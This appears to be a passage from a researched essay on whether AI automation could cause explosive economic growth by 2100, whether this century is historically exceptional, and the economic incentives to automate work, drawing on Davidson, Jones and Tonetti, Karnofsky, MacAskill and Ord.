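These findings weaken the case for extending the 2% trend to 2100. Growth stayed steady because research effort kept multiplying, and the number of human researchers can't multiply forever. Growth will probably slow unless something other than people starts doing the research.

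### How the loop broke and how machines could close it

In Kremer's and Roodman's models, early growth accelerated because more output led to more people and more ideas. That link broke around 1880, when families in the richer countries began to have fewer children as their incomes rose. Extra output then made people richer and better educated, but no longer increased the population.

Output still paid for more machines, but machines need workers. Davidson imagines a country that hands out more and more laptops. The first ones make people more productive, but eventually everyone has one and more laptops add nothing. Because the supply of people was no longer tied to output, growth stopped accelerating and came to depend on the number of researchers.

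An equation for the production of ideas makes this precise. If *A* is the level of technology and *R* is research effort, then

growth rate of *A* = *c* × *R* ÷ *A*^3,

where *c* is a constant. The exponent of 3 is close to what Bloom and colleagues' data imply for the United States. It means that after technology doubles, each further 1% improvement takes eight times as much research. To keep technology growing at 1% a year, research effort has to grow by about 3% a year.

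Davidson puts about 75% probability on the view that this kind of theory explains recent growth. An alternative explanation is that ideas became much harder to find in the twentieth century. But in several models Davidson examined, growth would have kept accelerating despite harder ideas if population had still risen with output. The fall in birth rates is therefore the more likely cause, though Davidson considers uncertainty about this reasonable.

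If firms can build machines that do everything a worker or researcher does, they can again turn extra output into extra workers. This would happen faster than before, because a factory can build a machine more quickly than parents can raise a child.

The table below gives this reference's own calculation for three simple economies. In all three, technology follows the idea equation and initially grows at 1% a year. People invest a fifth of output, 5% of machines wear out each year, and the machines are worth two and a half years of output at the start. The human population and the number of human researchers each grow by 1% a year. In the last economy, research effort grows in line with output because a fixed share of output pays for machine researchers.

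| Who does the work | Output growth at the start | After 30 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| People make goods and do research | 2.7% | 2.1% | 1.9% |
| Machines make goods, people do research | 4% | 6% | 7% |
| Machines do both | 4% | 9% | 22% |

Technology growth falls from 1% to below 0.6% a year within 50 years when people do all the research. It rises to more than 4% when machines do the research, even though ideas get harder to find at the same rate. In that case, output growth passes the 30% threshold for explosive growth within 55 years. So falling research productivity does not by itself prevent explosive growth, because research effort can grow faster than the difficulty of finding ideas.

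The result does not depend on machines being perfect replacements for everything. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu derive the general condition for growth to accelerate. If doubling research effort eventually raises technology by about 25%, as Bloom and colleagues estimate, then growth accelerates as long as doubling the number of machines raises output by more than about 60%. The natural guess is that output would double, since a second set of identical factories should produce as much as the first.

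They also show that growth could become explosive without new ideas if machine workers are cheap enough. They assume that the human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, and from 2023 hardware prices they calculate that each machine worker would cost about $15,000. At that price, an economy that invests a fifth of its output could expand its machine workforce fast enough to grow by 30% a year. If the brain performs ten times as many operations, the cost rises to $150,000 and explosive growth looks unlikely at 2023 hardware prices. The calculation leaves out the cost of robot bodies.

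### From a model to a probability

Davidson's 2021 study gives two probabilities of explosive growth by 2100. The main text says "more than 10%", from a better than 30% chance of developing sufficiently advanced AI in time and a better than one-in-three chance that explosive growth follows. An appendix gives a best guess of about 30%, in these steps:

- There is a 45% chance that by 2080 people will have developed a "virtual worker", AI that can do any job a top human could do remotely. The date leaves twenty years for growth to build up.
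- If so, there is an 80% chance that it tends to cause explosive growth.
- There is then a 75% chance that no unforeseen bottleneck stops it.

Multiplying these gives 27%, and explosive growth without such AI adds about another percentage point. Davidson says that on another day the answer might have been as low as 15% or as high as 60%. Most of the remaining probability is on slower growth, with about 40% on output per person growing less than 1.5% a year.

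Davidson's 30% already includes the chance that sufficiently advanced AI never arrives, and his estimate conditional on such AI is 60%. *Explosive growth from AI automation* mistakenly describes the 30% as the conditional figure.

The 45% in the first step comes mostly from Cotra's forecast of when people will be able to afford enough computing power, which Davidson weights at 70%. Davidson's own estimate, based on years of effort, is only about 15% by 2080. Replacing the 45% with this estimate and keeping the other two steps lowers the probability of AI-driven explosive growth to 9%. The lower figure is a better measure of what the general arguments contribute, because Cotra's forecast is evidence about AI itself.

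Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation and explosive growth by 2100 at about even. They considered nine objections and judged most of them individually unlikely to prevent it. Several of the objections depend on how badly the tasks that machines can't do hold back everything else, which is uncertain, so if one of these objections is right, others probably are too.

### Weak links

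Suppose a job has ten steps that take an hour each. A machine that does nine of them instantly cuts the time from ten hours to one, but improving the machine at those nine steps saves no more time. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this idea to AI and economic growth. They showed that essential tasks that are hard to improve can keep growth modest even when machines do almost everything else.

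Jones and Tonetti (2026) quantify these "weak links" in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* The key quantity is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. They use a value of 0.3. When the elasticity is below 1, every task is essential, and unlimited amounts of some tasks still give only limited output.

Software accounts for about 2% of US output. If machines could do all the work that software does now, and do it with infinite productivity, total output would rise by less than 1% at an elasticity of 0.3, and by 2% at an elasticity of 0.5. If they could do cognitive work that now earns a third of national income, output would rise by 18%. Something similar has already happened with computers. Jones points out that a desktop computer today has 100 million times more transistors than people could use in the 1970s, but nobody is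 100 million times more productive, because a person still has to decide, for example, which matrix the computer should invert.

These calculations hold the amount of every other task fixed. Erdil and Besiroglu let workers and equipment move from the automated tasks to the remaining ones. If machines do 90% of tasks with unlimited productivity and the elasticity is 0.5, output rises tenfold if no workers or equipment move and a hundredfold if they all do. Lawyers can't quickly become electricians, so the smaller gain is more realistic at first. Over several decades, people can retrain and students can choose different careers, so the larger gain becomes more relevant.

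Weak links also delay most of the gains until automation is nearly complete. With an elasticity of 0.5, Erdil and Besiroglu's formula makes output proportional to one divided by the square of the share of tasks that machines can't do. If machines take over 1% of all tasks each year, output quadruples in the first 50 years, growing about 3% a year, much as it does today. Over the next 40 years it rises another 25-fold, or 8% a year, and over the nine years after that it rises a hundredfold, or 67% a year.

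Assuming unlimited productivity exaggerates the final surge, because each machine worker needs computing power. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the computing hardware in the world in 2023 could have run at most 100 million simulated workers. But the example still shows why economists and AI researchers can accept the same model and make very different forecasts, because the result depends on how quickly machines take over tasks and whether they ever take over all of them.

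Jones and Tonetti simulated two possibilities. In one, machines throughout the economy keep improving at their historical pace, about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth in income per person rises only from 2% to 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. In the other, all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry have, 9.5 points a year faster than people. Growth then approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless people must always do some essential tasks. If 3% of tasks always require people, growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve.

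The faster simulation starts with growth of 4.2% a year and passes 6% by 2030. Actual US growth is still near 2%, so the economy is not currently on that path.

The slower one depends on ChatGPT's estimate of the share of tasks firms had automated since 1950. Jones and Tonetti asked it to make this estimate from lists of tasks, a step they call "heroic". If automation was really half as fast as that estimate, the advantage of machines over people in the private business sector could be as small as 0.1 points a year instead of 3.6. The numbers also change between drafts. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post from July, gives growth of 13% by 2040 in the fastest case, while the March draft has 9.6%.

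The blog's author expects automation to happen earlier than Jones is willing to consider, and therefore expects growth of at least 30% by 2040. Dominic Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, also traces most of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes weak links. Automation has never moved as fast as the optimists expect, which supports Jones and Tonetti on the pace. History is much less informative about the last few tasks to be automated, because no economy has come close to automating everything.

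Other recent models differ on how much AI could speed up growth. Jones and Tonetti list 2025 papers by Epoch AI and by Davidson and three co-authors among those that highlight the possibility of explosive growth. They also cite a paper by Benjamin Jones, who suggests that bottlenecks may limit growth even when AI automates research and development.

### Economists' forecasts for the next two decades

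Forecasts for the near future are much lower than models of full automation suggest. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, Daron Acemoglu (2025) estimates AI's effect on productivity by multiplying the share of tasks it affects by the average cost saving on those tasks. Savings of 14% on 5% of tasks, for example, would raise productivity by 0.7%. He estimates that total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital, will rise by no more than 0.66% over ten years. With the extra investment that AI encourages, output rises by 0.93–1.16% over the decade, according to a passage quoted on the blog Sex, Drugs and Economics (2025).

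Acemoglu thinks even this may be too high. The early evidence comes from tasks that are easy to learn and have a clear measure of success, and the savings may be smaller on tasks where the right decision depends on context.

The multiplication is sound for small changes, but the result depends entirely on the two numbers being multiplied. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's choices and estimated that AI would add 0.7 percentage points to productivity growth every year, about ten times Acemoglu's estimate. The formula also takes the set of tasks that AI can do as given, so with data on early language models, it estimates the economic gains from those models, not what would happen if later systems did most jobs or sped up research.

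Even on Aghion and Bunel's estimate, growth would rise only from about 2% to 2.7%. Jones expects AI to be the most transformative technology of the modern era, but also forecasts modest effects on growth for a decade or two (Conversable Economist, *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least*, 2026). Jones believes AI will change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. A forecaster can therefore agree with most economists about growth in 2035 and still consider transformation by 2100 likely.

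### Energy, experiments and regulation

Even an economy with machine workers for every task would need energy, land and raw materials. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that sunlight reaching the Earth carries about a thousand times as much energy as people use, and that cities and other built-up areas cover only about 1.5% of habitable land. Those limits leave room for output to grow roughly a hundredfold without any gain in efficiency. At 30% a year, that would take less than 18 years. Explosive growth could therefore start despite these physical limits, although they would end it fairly soon.

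The speed of construction could be a tighter limit than the total supply. To grow by 30% a year, a country would have to build power stations, mines and factories at about that rate. China's economy has grown by around 15% in its best years, so this would be about twice as fast as any large economy has managed. Erdil and Besiroglu also use past growth to estimate the chance of a new bottleneck. Growth has become about thirty times faster since early farming, and one serious bottleneck, slower population growth, appeared during that period. At that frequency, there is a 40% chance that another will appear before growth becomes ten times faster. They consider the true chance smaller, since they can't identify a specific input that would run short before then.

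Experiments are a harder problem for the idea equation, which assumes that more researchers can always speed up research. A trial that follows patients for five years takes five years no matter how many machines analyse the results. Laboratories can run more trials at once and simulate some of them, but if physical tests remain essential, they become a weak link in research itself. The growth rate in the calculation above would then fall between the last two rows of the table.

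In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Ramez Naam (2026) expects very rapid AI progress, but estimates from current data that the feedback from better AI to faster AI research would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. This is mainly evidence against a sudden takeoff within the next few years. The feedback that matters for growth over a century also includes the extra chips, laboratories and machine workers that a larger economy can afford.

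Governments could also slow growth deliberately, by restricting large training runs or requiring a person to supervise AI in courts and hospitals. If people had to do a quarter of all tasks and the elasticity were one third, automating everything else would raise output only eightfold. That is about 11% growth a year over twenty years. The effect would be the same if AI systems proved too unreliable to work without supervision.

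Regulation would have to last for decades and cover nearly every country to keep growth at its present rate. Britain banned the export of textile machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution, but people smuggled out machines and blueprints anyway, and Parliament repealed the bans by the 1840s. Erdil and Besiroglu expect AI regulation to resemble nuclear arms control, which has slowed the spread of nuclear weapons without stopping it. Davidson adds that a single country without the restrictions might be enough to speed up growth. This seems to overlook the country's size, because a small country growing at 30% a year would barely affect world output for a long time.

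### Looking for early signs

If growth were about to accelerate, some economic data should change first. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus built a model in which rapidly improving computers gradually replace labour. As they do, a rising share of national income goes to capital, the capital stock grows faster and faster, and productivity and wages accelerate. Nordhaus turned these predictions into seven tests and applied them to US data.

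The economy failed five of the tests. On the other two it was moving in the right direction, but so slowly that extending the trends puts the acceleration around 2100. Data for the information technology industry alone were slightly more favourable, but still implied a wait of several decades. Davidson concluded that the tests make explosive growth before 2040 less likely but hardly change its probability between 2050 and 2100.

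The tests used data only up to about 2014, and one of the measures has changed since. In Jones and Tonetti's figures for US private business, the share of income going to owners of capital was 35% in 1950, 33% in 2000 and 42% in 2023. At its pace since 2000, it would take about 150 more years to reach 100%. The rise may have nothing to do with AI, since most of those years came before useful language models. Income from computers is still only a few per cent of the US total, because their prices have fallen almost as fast as their use has spread.

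As of 2026, US growth remains on its long-run path, and most companies that use AI have not yet reported productivity gains. Employment has grown in some occupations exposed to AI. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because machines would soon read scans better. There are now more radiologists than in 2016, and they earn more. Jones uses weak links to explain this. Because radiologists do more than read scans, a machine that reads them well makes the rest of their work more valuable. Drivers may fare worse, because one machine could take over their whole job.

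How much steady growth since 1950 counts against transformation depends on when the transformation is supposed to happen. Predictions of 4% growth in rich countries by now were wrong, but the evidence against predictions about 2080 is much weaker. Jones and Tonetti ran their slower simulation for full automation, for a few tasks that always stay human, and for a case in between. The growth paths are indistinguishable for 75 years, and then growth explodes in one case and slows almost to a halt in another.

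Suppose a forecaster starts with Davidson's 30% probability of explosive growth by 2100. If explosive growth is coming, there might be a 90% chance that growth would still look ordinary in 2026. If it isn't, ordinary growth is nearly certain. Seeing ordinary growth should then lower the forecaster's probability from 30% to about 28%. It should lower the probability of explosive growth by 2035 much more, because explosive growth that early would require clear signs in the data soon.

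Signs of explosive growth might appear only shortly before it begins, because a fast-growing sector barely affects total growth while it is small, as in Hanson's model of successive eras. Rapid growth in the AI industry is not enough to predict an explosion, because many small industries have grown very fast for a few years and then levelled off. A better sign would be machines taking over tasks across many occupations, including the physical and supervisory tasks that now hold back the rest.

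## Whether this century can be exceptional

Some people dismiss the idea of transformative AI this century without looking at growth rates or years of research. They argue that humanity has had many centuries and may have many more, so it would be a strange coincidence if the decisive one were ours. Karnofsky writes that this argument is close to the main reason he once hesitated to believe this is the most important century.

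### The prior from counting centuries

In 2021 Karnofsky gave a 15–30% chance that this century is the most important in one sense or another. He put the chance of transformative AI by 2100 at two in three. If it arrived, he thought it at least 50% likely that humans would soon stop being the main force in world events, because digital people, misaligned AI or something similar had taken over. If that happened, he thought it at least 50% likely that whatever was in charge could create a galaxy-wide civilisation that stayed stable for billions of years. Multiplying these figures gives 33% for the takeover and 17% for the galactic civilisation, close to his range.

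Karnofsky counts centuries to show how unlikely it sounds that ours is the most important. Humans have existed for somewhere between 50,000 and 5 million years, depending on who counts as human, which is 500 to 50,000 centuries. If the future is as long as the past, there will be 1,000 to 100,000 centuries in total. If each is equally likely to be the most important, the chance that ours is falls between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. If civilisation lasts billions of years, there will be tens of millions of centuries, and the chance drops below 1 in 10 million.

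In *The Temporal Copernican Principle*, the essayist Freddie deBoer counts lifetimes in a similar way. A person who lives for 100 years is alive for 0.033% of humanity's 300,000 years (deBoer mistakenly writes 0.33%). Astronomers assume that the Earth has no special place in the universe, and deBoer wants commentators on AI to assume the same about our place in history unless they have extraordinary evidence.

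### MacAskill on the hinge of history

The philosopher William MacAskill (2020) makes the argument more precise in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* The phrase "hinge of history" comes from Derek Parfit, who thought that the next few centuries would be the most important in human history. MacAskill was asking a practical question about whether people who want to improve the far future should spend their money now or invest it. At a 5% real return, money grows 17,000-fold in 200 years, so spending it now makes sense only if today's opportunities are unusually good. He therefore defines the "influentialness" of a time as how much expected good someone can do by spending a given amount of resources directly at that time.

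He then asks how likely we are to be among the most influential of the astronomical number of people who will ever live. He argues that, before looking at any evidence, people should reason as if they were drawn at random from everyone who will ever exist, which is called the self-sampling assumption. Under this assumption, a random Scot has a 100 in 5.4 million chance of being one of the hundred funniest people in Scotland. If a hundred trillion people are still to come, each of us has a 1 in 100 million chance of being among the million most influential. If a trillion trillion are to come, the chance is about the same as that of being dealt a royal flush three times in a row.

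A claim can have a tiny prior and still be believable. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a probability of about 1 in 10^68, yet we believe it when we see it. But if the cards come out in perfect order, suit by suit, we suspect that nobody shuffled them. MacAskill finds the claim that we live at the most influential time ever "fishy" in the same way. When an argument reaches that conclusion, he thinks the argument is more likely to contain a mistake than the conclusion is to be true.

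MacAskill also estimates how much evidence it would take to overcome the prior. A Bayes factor measures how many times more likely the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. A medical trial with a *p*-value of 0.05 has a Bayes factor of around 3, and statisticians call a factor of 100 decisive. Raising a probability from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 takes a factor of more than 10 million. He doubts that informal arguments about future technology deserve that much weight.

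However, very large Bayes factors are common in everyday life. In Astral Codex Ten's *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism*, the blogger Scott Alexander points out that a baby has only a 0.05% chance of being born in Los Angeles, but seeing the Hollywood sign outside the maternity ward window is enough to show that it was born there. MacAskill's doubt is reasonable for arguments about distant events, but it would be much weaker if we directly observed a transformation under way.

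In an earlier forum post, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, MacAskill (2019) started from a prior of 1 in 100,000 that this century is the most influential. He supposed that people in at least one of the past hundred centuries would have had equally impressive evidence that theirs was the most influential. If so, such evidence has a Bayes factor of at most about 100, which raises the probability to at most about 1 in 1,000. His final estimate was between 0.1% and 1%, a range he called "very made-up and very unstable".

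### If the future may be short

The tiny prior depends on a vast future. *The hinge of history hypothesis* (Mogensen 2022) shows what happens if we are unsure whether there will be one. Suppose civilisation is equally likely to last 10 more centuries or 10 million. The chance that this century is the most important of those to come is 1 in 10 if the future is short and 1 in 10 million if it is long. Under the self-sampling assumption, the prior is the average of these two chances, which is 5%, rather than the 1 in 5 million suggested by the average length of about 5 million centuries.

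Mogensen gives the example of a 10% chance that the present generation is the last. This chance alone makes the prior at least ten trillion times higher than MacAskill's figure, which assumes a trillion trillion future people.

MacAskill can reply that he built the vast future into the claim he was testing, so his number still holds for it. Mogensen answers that Parfit meant something else. Parfit thought these centuries were decisive because humanity might not survive them, and if we already knew that trillions of people would follow, there would be no need to prevent extinction now. Mogensen seems right about Parfit, but his answer helps Karnofsky less, because Karnofsky's 17% is for a century that leads to billions of years of civilisation, which is the case where the prior is tiny.

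### Ord's prior for early times

Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies threats to humanity's survival, replied to MacAskill's 2019 post that the argument's conclusion depends mostly on the choice of prior. Ord thinks it is wrong to give every century an equal chance. A century could be decisive because humanity dies out in it, or because one set of values becomes permanent, which MacAskill calls value lock-in. If either happens early, it can't happen later. For example, if an event has a 1% chance of happening in each century until it occurs, it has a 1% chance of happening in the first century but only a 0.37% chance of happening in the hundredth, because it has probably happened by then.

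Nobody knows the rate, so Ord uses Laplace's rule of succession. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries without such an event, so the rule gives this century a 1 in 2,002 chance. Ord prefers a variant that halves this. He then counts people instead of centuries, as we did earlier for the two revolutions. About a twentieth of the people who have ever lived are alive now, so the chance rises to 5%, or 2.5% with the variant. The birth figures we used earlier give similar results for 2027 to 2100, about 7%, or 4% with the variant.

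MacAskill raises several objections to using Laplace's rule here. Under the rule, the first person ever born should assign a 50% chance to being the strongest person who will ever live, even if billions will probably follow. If there will be exactly three people, their chances of being the most influential add up to only 75%, although one of them must be. The probability for this century also depends on where the count starts. It is roughly 1% counting from the beginning of civilisation, about 100 centuries ago, and less than one in a million counting from the first mammals.

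Ord replies that he would not use the rule for strength when the total population is known, because one strong person doesn't prevent a stronger one later. He would use it for events such as extinction, which rule out later ones. That also deals with the three people, since a permanent lock-in need not happen in anyone's lifetime. The problem of the starting point is more serious, though counting people reduces it, as it did for the two revolutions. Ord adds that MacAskill's prior implies almost no chance of extinction or lock-in in the next century, which also seems fishy.

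Another participant in the discussion compared both priors with history. Under MacAskill's prior, people would have been extremely unlikely to reach the Moon within humanity's first million years, while under Ord's they would have been unlikely to take as long as they did. History therefore counts against spreading the chances evenly over a vast future, but doesn't show that Ord's alternative is right.

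Favouring early times also raises the chance that the decisive time is already over. One commenter started with a 20% chance that it was in the past and a 1% chance that it would come in the next ten centuries. After considering that earlier people can influence later ones but not the reverse, the commenter raised the first to over 50% and the second to only 2%.

MacAskill agrees that earlier generations deserve more weight, but thinks Ord's prior gives them too much. Their exchange supports Ord's more modest point that reasonable priors differ by a factor of many thousands, so an argument that relies on one particular tiny prior can't settle whether this century is exceptional.

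### Near the start, and growing fast

Karnofsky argues that a very long future makes our position unusual. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, we live very close to its beginning, before it has spread beyond one planet. He finds it reasonable to expect a stable galactic civilisation to begin sometime in the next 1,000 centuries, or to give it a 10% chance of beginning in the next 100. Either way, each century has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being when it begins. His own estimate for this century is still much higher, at 15–30%. He puts the gap at about a hundredfold, but these figures make it 150- to 300-fold.

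Recent centuries are unusual in other ways too. The world economy has grown more in the past two centuries than in all earlier history. Karnofsky also cites Isaac Asimov's *Chronology of Science and Discovery*, which starts in 4 million BC but covers the years after 1500 in 553 of its 654 pages. He acknowledges that such books may over-represent the recent past, but the imbalance is very large.

MacAskill considers fast growth the best argument against his view. When technology advances quickly, people are more likely to find an invention that decides the future. If there is a 10% chance that the most influential time falls in a period of unusually fast growth, and such a period can last only about 10,000 years, then there is at least a 10% chance that we live in the most influential 10,000 years. Spread over 100 centuries, however, this is only 0.1% for each, so the argument does not single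 out this century.

The table shows how strong the evidence would have to be under each prior to reach 15%, the bottom of Karnofsky's range.

| Way of setting the prior | Chance for this century | Bayes factor needed to reach 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Equal chances over billions of years | 1 in 10 million | 1.8 million |
| Equal chances over 100,000 centuries | 1 in 100,000 | 18,000 |
| Galactic civilisation begins within 1,000 centuries | 1 in 1,000 | 180 |
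| The decisive century is one of the 80 fastest-growing | 1 in 80 | 14 |
| Ord's rule, counting people | 1 in 20 | 3 |

Someone who starts from the first row can reasonably reject any argument about the future, but ordinary good evidence is enough to persuade someone who starts from either of the last two rows.

### Why present growth can't last

The figure of 80 centuries comes from Karnofsky's calculation in *This Can't Go On*. After 8,200 years of growth at 2% a year, the economy would be 1.02^8200, or about 3 × 10^70, times its present size. On a high estimate, the Milky Way contains about 5 × 10^69 atoms, and nobody could travel beyond the galaxy in that time without going faster than light. Each atom would therefore have to support about six economies the size of today's world economy.

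The result hardly depends on the number of atoms. If people could reach only a hundredth of them, the limit would come 230 years sooner, because the economy would grow a hundredfold in that time. The growth rate matters more. At 1% a year, reaching the same limit would take over 16,000 years. Hanson had made a similar calculation with the economy doubling every 15 years. His figures, as quoted in Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth*, imply that output would multiply by 10^200 in ten thousand years.

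Karnofsky wrote a follow-up, *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, for readers who objected that creativity could keep improving people's lives without using more materials. Atoms do not strictly limit economic value. But if the population stayed the same, each person's yearly consumption would have to be worth 10^70 times what it is today, and it is hard to imagine what that could mean.

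Growth in energy use would run into limits much sooner. According to the blog Do the Math, if energy use grew by 2.3% a year, in 275 years it would reach the most that solar panels covering the world's land could practically supply. But energy use need not rise with economic output. MacAskill notes that the US economy grew by about 50% over twenty years without using more energy.

The calculation shows that growth at today's rate is temporary, but not when it will end. In *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?*, Karnofsky says people commonly react by asking him to call back in a few thousand years. That reaction is reasonable for a forecast about 2100, because if present growth were equally likely to end in any of the next 8,200 years, the chance that it ends by 2100 would be 0.9%.

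Laplace's rule gave a 33% chance that the growth trend would break by 2100, because the trend is only about 150 years old. The rule estimates how long something will last from how long it has lasted so far, while the method that gave 0.9% spreads the chances evenly over a long future. The same difference in method explains the disagreement between MacAskill and Ord.

Karnofsky describes three ways growth could end. It could stagnate as new ideas and resources gradually run out, collapse after a global catastrophe, or explode, speeding up until it hits physical limits. An economy that doubled every year would reach those limits within about 250 years, and one that doubled every month would reach them within 20 years. Only the explosion resembles what most people expect from transformative AI, and stagnation or collapse could prevent anyone from building it. The limit on growth is a good reason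 to doubt that the distant future will look like the last century, but it adds very little to the probability of transformative AI by 2100.

### Does every generation think it is special?

DeBoer suspects that people believe their times are important because they want to be important themselves. MacAskill uses an ancient example to show how easily people overrate the events in front of them. Li Si, an adviser in the Chinese state of Qin, urged his ruler to conquer the rival states at once and called the opportunity the "one moment in 10,000 ages".

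Yet Li Si was partly right. Qin unified China in 221 BCE, and emperors ruled it for most of the next two thousand years. People can be right that they live at an important moment and still be wrong that it is the most important in 10,000 ages.

If every generation feels that its time is exceptional, that feeling has a Bayes factor of 1 and is not evidence. To show that our time is different, we need evidence that most earlier generations could not have had. Economic growth of several per cent a year and nuclear weapons both qualify. Alexander notes that humanity's closest approach to self-destruction in 300,000 years was probably a nuclear false alarm in 1983, during deBoer's lifetime. If dangers were spread evenly over the years, the closest approach would be very unlikely to fall within his lifetime.

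This evidence separates the last two centuries from earlier ones, but it does little to separate the twenty-first from the twentieth. In a later essay, *To Learn to Live in a Mundane Universe*, deBoer argues, much as Gordon does, that daily life has changed far less since about 1970 than in the century before. If so, the twentieth century is a stronger candidate for an exceptional century than ours. But this also undermines his principle, because it means a highly exceptional period ended only about fifty years ago. Counting lifetimes over 300,000 years would have made that seem very unlikely.

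The best evidence that this century is different would have to come from AI itself, such as machines that can carry out research without people. Karnofsky warns against refusing to consider such evidence. Some people will presumably live in the most important century, and a rule that makes everyone deny living in it would mislead those people.

### MacAskill's later position

MacAskill has since moved much closer to the people he criticised. His 2022 book *What We Owe the Future* compares history to molten glass, which people can shape while it is hot but not after it has set. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* calls this idea of "early plasticity, later rigidity" contentious. If it is right, early centuries have more influence than later ones, as Ord had argued.

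In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, MacAskill went further, saying he took seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years. He had been informally comparing forecasts from the outside view with forecasts based on how particular trends work. The second kind had been more accurate about the spread of COVID-19, the arrival of vaccines, solar power and progress in AI. He also thought the evidence about AI had become much better, because models were doing well on tests of machine learning research.

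Another argument depends less on what AI can do. Investment in AI is growing unusually fast because companies are turning AI from a tiny part of the economy into a large one, which can happen only once. MacAskill therefore expects unusually large progress towards AGI over the following five to ten years.

The comparison of forecasting methods is the weakest of these reasons. It was informal, which MacAskill regrets, and he picked the cases himself. He also acknowledges that superforecasters do not share many of his views. The evidence about AI is stronger, and he can accept it without abandoning his earlier arithmetic, because he had always accepted that strong enough evidence could overcome a low prior.

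### Arrival and importance are separate claims

The discussion so far has been about whether this century is the most important, but transformative AI could arrive by 2100 without making it so. Only one century can be the most important, while any number can contain a transformation as large as the Industrial Revolution. If civilisation lasts 10 million centuries and one in ten contains such a transformation, a randomly chosen century has a 10% chance of containing one and a 1 in 10 million chance of being the most important.

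If transformative AI is the only thing that could make this century the most important, the two probabilities are related as follows:

chance of most important century = chance of transformative AI × chance that it makes this century the most important.

If there is a 20% chance of transformative AI and a 1% chance that it has this effect, the combined probability is 0.2%. This is within the range MacAskill gave in 2019, so even his sceptical estimate is compatible with a substantial chance of transformative AI.

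The low prior should change a forecast of when transformative AI will arrive only if the forecaster thinks its arrival would probably decide the rest of history. Karnofsky's figures imply at least a one-in-four chance of a lasting galactic civilisation if transformative AI arrives. On those figures, if this century has at most a 1% chance of being the most important, transformative AI has at most a 4% chance of arriving in it. But a forecaster who finds 4% too low can instead conclude that AI is less likely to settle the future. MacAskill's chapter similarly argues that people who doubt we live at the hinge of history must reject the theory that superintelligence will quickly take control of everything. They can reject it without expecting AI to arrive late.

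His definition of influence separates the two claims further. MacAskill argues that people have become more influential over time because they know more. An educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms, and would have done better to leave money to us than to try to improve the far future directly. By the same reasoning, our descendants will use money better than we can. Mogensen objects that MacAskill never makes clear what counts as spending and what as investing. Even if the argument works, it is about who can do the most good with money, so AI could still transform the world at a time when people had little idea how to steer it.

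The right base rate for transformative AI is therefore how often transformations happen, not how many centuries there are. Alexander estimates that a lifetime like deBoer's contains about 15% of all technological and economic progress so far, measured in proportional terms. Given two past revolutions, that implies roughly a 30% chance of another in a lifetime. The 15% may be too high, because he says world output has tripled since deBoer was born, and a tripling is only about a tenth of all the doublings since 10,000 BCE in Roodman's data. Using a tenth instead would lower the chance to about 20%. Both results are close to the 26% we got earlier by counting doublings, but they are not independent support for it, because all three rely on the same two revolutions.

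## The economic incentive to automate work

Counting past revolutions gives no reason to expect that AI, rather than some other technology, will cause the next one. Economic incentives do point to AI. The argument has three steps:

- Workers receive about half of the world's income, so machines that could do their work would be worth tens of trillions of dollars a year.
- Companies and governments will therefore pay for attempts to build such machines, on a scale that few technologies have ever had.
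- If success is possible, more attempts should bring it sooner.

There is little doubt that automating work would be very valuable. It is less clear that investors will fund such a distant goal, or that their money will be enough to reach it.

### What the prize is worth

The International Labour Organization estimates that workers earned about 52% of world income in 2024, counting self-employed people's earnings as well as wages. The World Bank puts world output that year at about $111 trillion, so labour income was about $58 trillion, roughly twice the output of the United States.

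AI companies would get only a fraction of this. Competition would push the price of machine labour down towards its cost, and customers would keep most of the gain. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), Nordhaus estimated that innovators kept about 2% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. If AI companies kept 2% of the value of all labour, they would make about $1.16 trillion a year.

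Suppose investors see a 10% chance of winning, in 20 years, an income of $1.16 trillion a year that continues indefinitely, and they want a return of 10% a year. The income would be worth 1.16/0.10, or $11.6 trillion, when it begins, and 11.6/1.10^20, or about $1.7 trillion, today. A 10% chance of it is worth about $170 billion, which is the most these investors should spend today. The table gives the same calculation for other delays and rates of return.

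| Time until success | Worth spending today at a 10% return | Worth spending today at a 5% return |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | $450 billion | $1,420 billion |
| 20 years | $170 billion | $870 billion |
| 40 years | $26 billion | $330 billion |

Private investors have little reason to spend money now for a return that is 40 years away, even an enormous one. AI companies have reduced this problem by selling systems that do small parts of people's jobs. Customers pay for help with programming or translation today, and the revenue helps fund research on more general systems.

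Taxes add to the incentive. Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020) that the United States taxed labour at more than 25% in the 2010s, but equipment and software at about 5% by the end of the decade. A firm can therefore save money by replacing a worker with a machine, even if the machine costs slightly more before tax.

### Evidence that incentives steer invention

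Economists have tested whether inventors respond to potential profits. David Popp's *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices* (2002) compared energy prices with American patents in eleven energy technologies, including solar power and heat pumps, from 1970 to 1994. In the long run, a 10% rise in energy prices increased patenting in these technologies by about 3.5% relative to other patents. More than half of the effect came within five years. Popp also found that inventors patented more when they had better earlier inventions to build on.

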